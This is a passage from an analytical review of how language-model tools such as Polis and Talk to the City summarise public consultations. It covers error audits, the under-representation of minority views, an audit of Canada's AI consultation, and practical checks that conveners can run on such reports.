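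Fewer than half of the members responded, and many of those voted without giving a reason. The report separated positive from negative comments and divided the rest into six clear subject areas. But it had fewer topics than other reports with similar numbers of respondents, and far fewer claims under each subtopic. Some quotes were too short to convey the technical and economic reasoning behind a claim.

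Turan and McKenzie blame low motivation, not the language model. People at a workshop talk because others are there, while someone answering a bot can vote and leave. As a remedy, they propose the interviewing feature that AOI was developing. They also conclude that combining votes with written comments can explain why the majority voted as it did. That inference is safe only if the people who wrote comments had much the same reasons as those who only voted. Otherwise, the report could attribute a proposal's success to the arguments of a few commenters when most of its support came from people who wrote nothing and had other reasons. A convener could reduce this risk by asking a random sample of voters for their reasons.

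### Language models in Polis

In 2023, Small and colleagues on the Polis team worked with Anthropic to run experiments on data from a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, in which about 2,000 of the area's 65,000 residents had taken part. As well as finding topics, they had Claude summarise the statements together with the votes of each opinion group. The Recursive Public map had left out votes.

The summaries matched the team's own analysis, but some were poorly worded. One read, "Group 0 mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis." A reader can't tell whether the group was worried about opioids or thought that others were exaggerating.

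When Anthropic released a version of Claude that could take in the whole conversation at once, Small and colleagues asked for the topics and the differences between the groups in one pass, and got a more useful answer. In Claude's summary, one group was keener on affordable homes and the other on limiting multi-family developments. On drugs, one leaned towards treating addiction as a health issue and the other towards harsher sentences. A topic-by-topic account of disagreement like this would have helped in the Recursive Public pilot.

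The team also asked Claude to write statements that everyone might support. It produced six, including "There is always room for improvement" followed by some praise for diversity. The team thought they sounded like typical consensus statements, but only a live vote could show whether people agreed with them, and it would not show whether they were worth making. At the autumn meeting recorded by moda, Turan made a similar complaint about an earlier DeepMind project, saying that everyone agrees bike lanes are good and the useful question is whether to remove road lanes to make room for them.

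Participants may vote differently on a statement if they know a model wrote it, but hiding that fact would be dishonest. Small and colleagues suggest telling people that the conversation contains machine-written statements and identifying each one only after they have voted on it, or at the end.

In the most ambitious experiment, the researchers gave a language model a participant's past votes and asked it to predict whether that person would agree with another statement. Its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, so when it gave a 90% chance of agreement, people agreed about 90% of the time. Most of its predictions had at least 90% confidence. Polis could use such predictions instead of averages to fill the gaps in the vote matrix, but the model would be most likely to mispredict the votes of people with unusual combinations of views. Small and colleagues firmly reject replacing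 participants with predictions, which they call potentially "catastrophic" for deliberation.

Since then, Polis's makers have started work on a new version. mySociety's *Q&A for ‘Tech for deliberation and participation’ TICTeC 2025 session* (2025) lists a talk by Colin Megill on updates to Polis, along with a "Pol.is 2.0 sneak preview". Second-hand descriptions of 2.0 mention topic maps, machine-written consensus statements and reports that cite the statements behind each point. The Computational Democracy Project's home page describes Polis as using "advanced statistics and machine learning" and doesn't mention 2.0 or language models. Conveners should check whether the hosted service offers these features before planning around them.

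If Polis does all this itself, users will have less reason to export its data to Talk to the City. The main remaining difference will be that Talk to the City can take in hours of recorded conversation, while Polis can put any statement to a vote, even a machine-written one. Talk to the City displays imported votes only in basic graphs, according to the AI Objectives Institute.

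## What language-model summaries add and how to check them

Few conveners can afford to pay people to read and sort hundreds of long answers. The AI Objectives Institute (AOI) estimates that Talk to the City did this in 2024 for under $10 per hundred answers. Readers who doubt a claim can also open the quote behind it, which an ordinary executive summary doesn't allow.

### What readers of the AI Assembly report valued

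AOI also says that its reports reveal themes nobody planned for. Its main example is the report on Taiwan's AI Assembly workshops. The organisers had settled the questions beforehand in interviews with experts, yet the report had headings that cut across the workshop subjects. Turan and McKenzie expect a human author would have followed the workshop topics more closely, but they do not compare the report with one written by a person. Some of the extra material, such as a subtopic on how it felt to attend, was of little use to a ministry.

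People from AOI and Taiwan's digital ministry then interviewed several users who knew other online consultation tools. The users agreed that the report conveyed the context and nuance of the debate better than earlier tools, including Polis. Some thought it was less biased than a summary by an opinionated person, and easy to follow even for people who had missed the workshops. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the interviewers had built the tool or were using it. Talk to the City also had full transcripts, whereas Polis takes only short statements, so a good human summary of the same transcripts might have pleased these users just as much.

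### Mistakes that participants found, and some they couldn't

AOI's most careful check was in a project called Heal Michigan. In summer 2023, AOI and Silent Cry, a non-profit that supports former prisoners and their families, collected video interviews with 12 people in Michigan, ten of whom had been in prison. GPT-4 extracted 529 claims from about eight hours of video, and the interviewees reviewed them and flagged 26 (4.91%). Seven were inaccurate, four were under the wrong topic, and the other 15 were duplicates or claims that interviewees wanted removed for other reasons. The team corrected the first 11 and deleted the other 15 (2.84% of all claims).

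AOI calls 4.91% the error rate and 2.84% the "revised error rate", but neither measures accuracy well. A duplicate can be accurate, and only seven claims (1.3%) misstated what someone had said. The revised rate counts claims that were no longer in the report. But six of the 12 interviewees flagged nothing, while one flagged five of 37 claims, so some may have read less closely than others.

The interviewees also saw only what GPT-4 had kept. One woman did everything right after she left prison but could not find housing, and she moved into an abandoned house because she felt safest there. She repaired it over the years, and the owner eventually signed it over to her. Turan and McKenzie report that no version of the report included this story among its quotes on housing. GPT-4 tended to reduce such stories to the claim that people need better access to housing, which is obvious without watching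 eight hours of video.

In one version of the AI Assembly report, GPT-4 made a different mistake by merging two quotes into one claim. In one quote, a participant asked whether smart wheelchairs would mean fewer trips to hospital for patients. The other was a question about whether technology would reduce the number of people who accompany patients there. GPT-4 wrote that technology may reduce how often caregivers visit the hospital. Both quotes are genuine and both links work, so a reader would notice the mistake only by opening and comparing the two quotes.

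AOI's process card gives a less favorable figure than the Michigan review. In the reports AOI had produced by May 2024, up to 10% of the extracted opinions repeated another opinion in the same topic or were in the wrong topic. Repetition can mislead readers because the software sorts topics by their number of claims, so duplicates can change a topic's rank.

All these figures come from 2023 and 2024, and the two case studies used GPT-4. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, so a convener should ask AOI for results from the model now in use. In May 2024 AOI was comparing its reports with topic modelling, an older statistical technique that finds themes from words that tend to occur together. That comparison can show what a language model adds to cheaper software, but not necessarily which opinions a report leaves out.

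### Whether minority opinions survive

The Recursive Public team hoped that clustering ideas instead of people would make minority opinions less likely to disappear, but its filter could remove the opinions of large minorities. If 40% of voters agreed with a statement and 60% disagreed, neither side met the 75% threshold, and the statement never reached the map. A statement that only 10% supported could stay on the map, as something the other 90% rejected.

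A later, much larger study, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), tested newer models on the same problem. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated a summary, partly on how well it represented that opinion. The researchers trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models from 0 to 1.

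To study minority opinions, the researchers gathered 1,000 new responses to each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They asked respondents whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented the people who said yes less well than the rest. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers instead used software to identify unusual answers, regardless of how respondents saw their own opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by no more than 0.002, so chance does not explain the gaps. The gaps are modest, although the best and worst of the 18 models were only about 0.07 apart in overall score.

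The scores are approximate. The small model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, far better than the 0.20 of the best general-purpose model but well short of 1. People who believe they are in a minority may also be mistaken. The self-described minority and the unusual answers overlapped by less than 10%. Some of the self-described minority had written only that they weren't sure, and a summary that gives little space to such answers hasn't necessarily suppressed dissent.

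These models wrote their summaries directly from many opinions at once. Talk to the City extracts claims from one response at a time, which gives an unusual opinion a better chance of appearing in the report with its quote attached. The risk is greater when the model draws up the topics and merges claims, because it then handles many responses together. I would therefore apply the study's result to the headings and any written overview, and much less to the list of claims.

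Polis can also leave out minority views. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) points out that if 51% of participants agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, Polis's list of the most popular comments will contain only the first set. To try to correct for this, Polis also lists the comments that distinguish each opinion group. Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, tested this approach in a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample. Participants judged how well different selections of comments represented their concerns. Polis's method consistently did worse than one from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences, that picks comments to cover all perspectives. The trial compared ways of choosing people's own comments, so it provides no evidence about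 Talk to the City, but it shows that a convener can improve on Polis's summary without having a language model rewrite anything.

### An audit of Canada's AI consultation

Canada's government received more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people when it consulted the public on its AI strategy in 2025 and 2026. Officials classified the responses with several language models, with human review at several stages, and used the results to help draft the official report. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) checked two of the report's six-sentence summaries against the original answers. One covered education and skills (2,496 people) and the other covered safety and public trust (2,757 people).

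Mahajan turned every answer and every summary sentence into an embedding, and scored each participant by the similarity between their answer and the closest sentence. The official summaries averaged 0.51 for education and 0.53 for trust. When six randomly chosen answers replaced the summary, the averages over 2,000 draws were 0.57 and 0.58. By this measure, the official summaries were 9.1% and 8.0% worse than random quotes. Style may explain part of the difference, since members of the public probably sound more like one another than like a government report.

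Mahajan classed people as excluded if they scored more than one standard deviation below the average. This excluded group was 16.9% for education and 15.3% for trust. These totals mean little, because about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution lies below that line, however good the summary is. The differences between clusters of similar answers are more informative.

| Cluster | Topic | People | Below the cutoff |
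|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 193 | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology | Education | 173 | 78.6% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 251 | 50.2% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 387 | 40.3% |
| Rejection of AI and its implications | Trust | 321 | 33.0% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | Education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Workforce skills for the digital economy | Education | 335 | 0.0% |
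| Building public trust in AI | Trust | 503 | 0.0% |

Mahajan thinks the summaries clearly left out critics of AI. The top two rows support this, but the sceptics about AI in education were almost all above the cutoff, and half of those who wanted transparency and regulation were below it. The trust summary mentioned strong scepticism and strict regulation, yet 88% of the most distrustful cluster still counted as excluded. The summary may have failed to capture their point, or the measure may have failed to detect that it did, and someone would have to read the answers to find out. Mahajan accepts that a low score is a reason to investigate, not proof of exclusion, since "AI will destroy the teaching profession" could fairly be summarised as "concerns about job displacement" and still score only moderately.

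The audit's finding about key phrases is less persuasive. At most 18% of the participants' key phrases appeared in the summaries, which Mahajan calls inconsistent with "good-faith compression". But each topic had more than 2,200 such phrases, and six sentences could not have held most of them.

The audit also can't separate the models' influence on the text from that of the officials who edited it. A Talk to the City report, with its hundreds of claims, would probably cover far more of the answers. Mahajan's score could still help a convener find the answers that resemble none of the claims.

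### Objections of principle

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, think summarising public submissions could help governments listen to more people, but they worry about those who lose the argument. People accept a defeat more readily when they can see how it came about, as they can with a majority vote. If the losing side can easily challenge a summary, it has a good reason to reject any decision the government bases on it.

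Lazar and Manuali would also hold a model to a higher standard than a civil servant. A civil servant can answer for mistakes, and the biases of many people partly cancel out, while a widely used model brings the same bias to every consultation. They add that models summarise common points well but tend to miss rare and important ones, such as a warning from a few people that a policy would seriously harm them. Turan and McKenzie see a related risk that their own tool may soften participants' opinions, because developers train models to avoid offensive output.

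Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, defend the use of AI in public deliberation. They concede that summaries often under-represent minorities and agree that models should not make decisions, but argue that officials already struggle to get anything useful out of mass comments and that human facilitators are too expensive to work with tens of thousands of people. Their argument is fair when nobody would otherwise read the answers. It is less convincing once a summary reaches a minister, because the summary can then shape the decision even if no model formally makes it. Talk to the City's quotes meet part of this objection, since the losing side can inspect them, but they don't show why the model chose those topics or left a story out.

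Connor (2026) argues in *Computing consensus* that Polis and its experiments with language models create "illusions of consensus". Connor compares the consensus statements that Claude wrote for Bowling Green with the residents' own most popular statements. Claude produced general sentiments about what "we" should do, such as working for the wellbeing of as many people as possible. The residents wanted more competition between cable companies and better traffic flow on Scottsville Road. By 509 votes to 23, they also wanted officials connected to a project to abstain from voting on it. Claude's statements left out both the conflict and the people responsible for resolving it.

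This criticism applies convincingly to those six statements but less so to Polis, because the residents' specific, pointed demands came to light through Polis votes. Connor also quotes a Dutch convener who gave up on Polis because the statements it listed as consensus were unrelated to one another. Talk to the City would at least have sorted them by subject, but its claims can be as bland as Claude's statements, as its claim about access to housing shows.

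Audrey Tang takes a more favourable view of paraphrase. In moda's transcript of the autumn 2023 meeting, Tang says that a paraphrase may be barely acceptable to the speaker, yet may be what lets the other side understand the idea. "So, this bug is actually a feature," Tang says, provided each step is small enough that speakers don't disown it. Tang was talking about planned chatbot and translation features, not about reports. A speaker can object to a bad paraphrase in a live conversation, but someone quoted in a report may never see it, and an official who reads only the claim will take the compromise wording for the speaker's own position.

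### How to check a report

A convener can guard against most of these problems with four checks, ideally before publication:

1. **Ask participants to review their own claims.** In Michigan this meant about 44 claims per person. The convener has to plan for it, because once the answers are anonymous there may be no way to send the claims back. Recording how many people actually replied helps readers judge a low error rate.
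2. **Open every quote behind a merged claim.** This is how a reader would catch a mistake like the one about hospital visits.
3. **Look for omissions in the original answers.** Someone who hasn't seen the report should read a random sample, note the main points and stories, and then search the report for them. If 60 answers reveal nothing missing, the convener can be about 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 20 has a missing point. It is also worth reading the answers that score lowest on Mahajan's measure, since a small group can easily escape a random sample.
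4. **Recompute every vote total from the exported data.** This would have exposed the impossible totals in Claude's summary of the youth cohort. For the opinion groups, the convener should run the fresh grouping that Gelauff recommends and publish the method. If a report cites statements as evidence, as people say Polis 2.0's do, someone should also check that those statements support the sentence that cites them.
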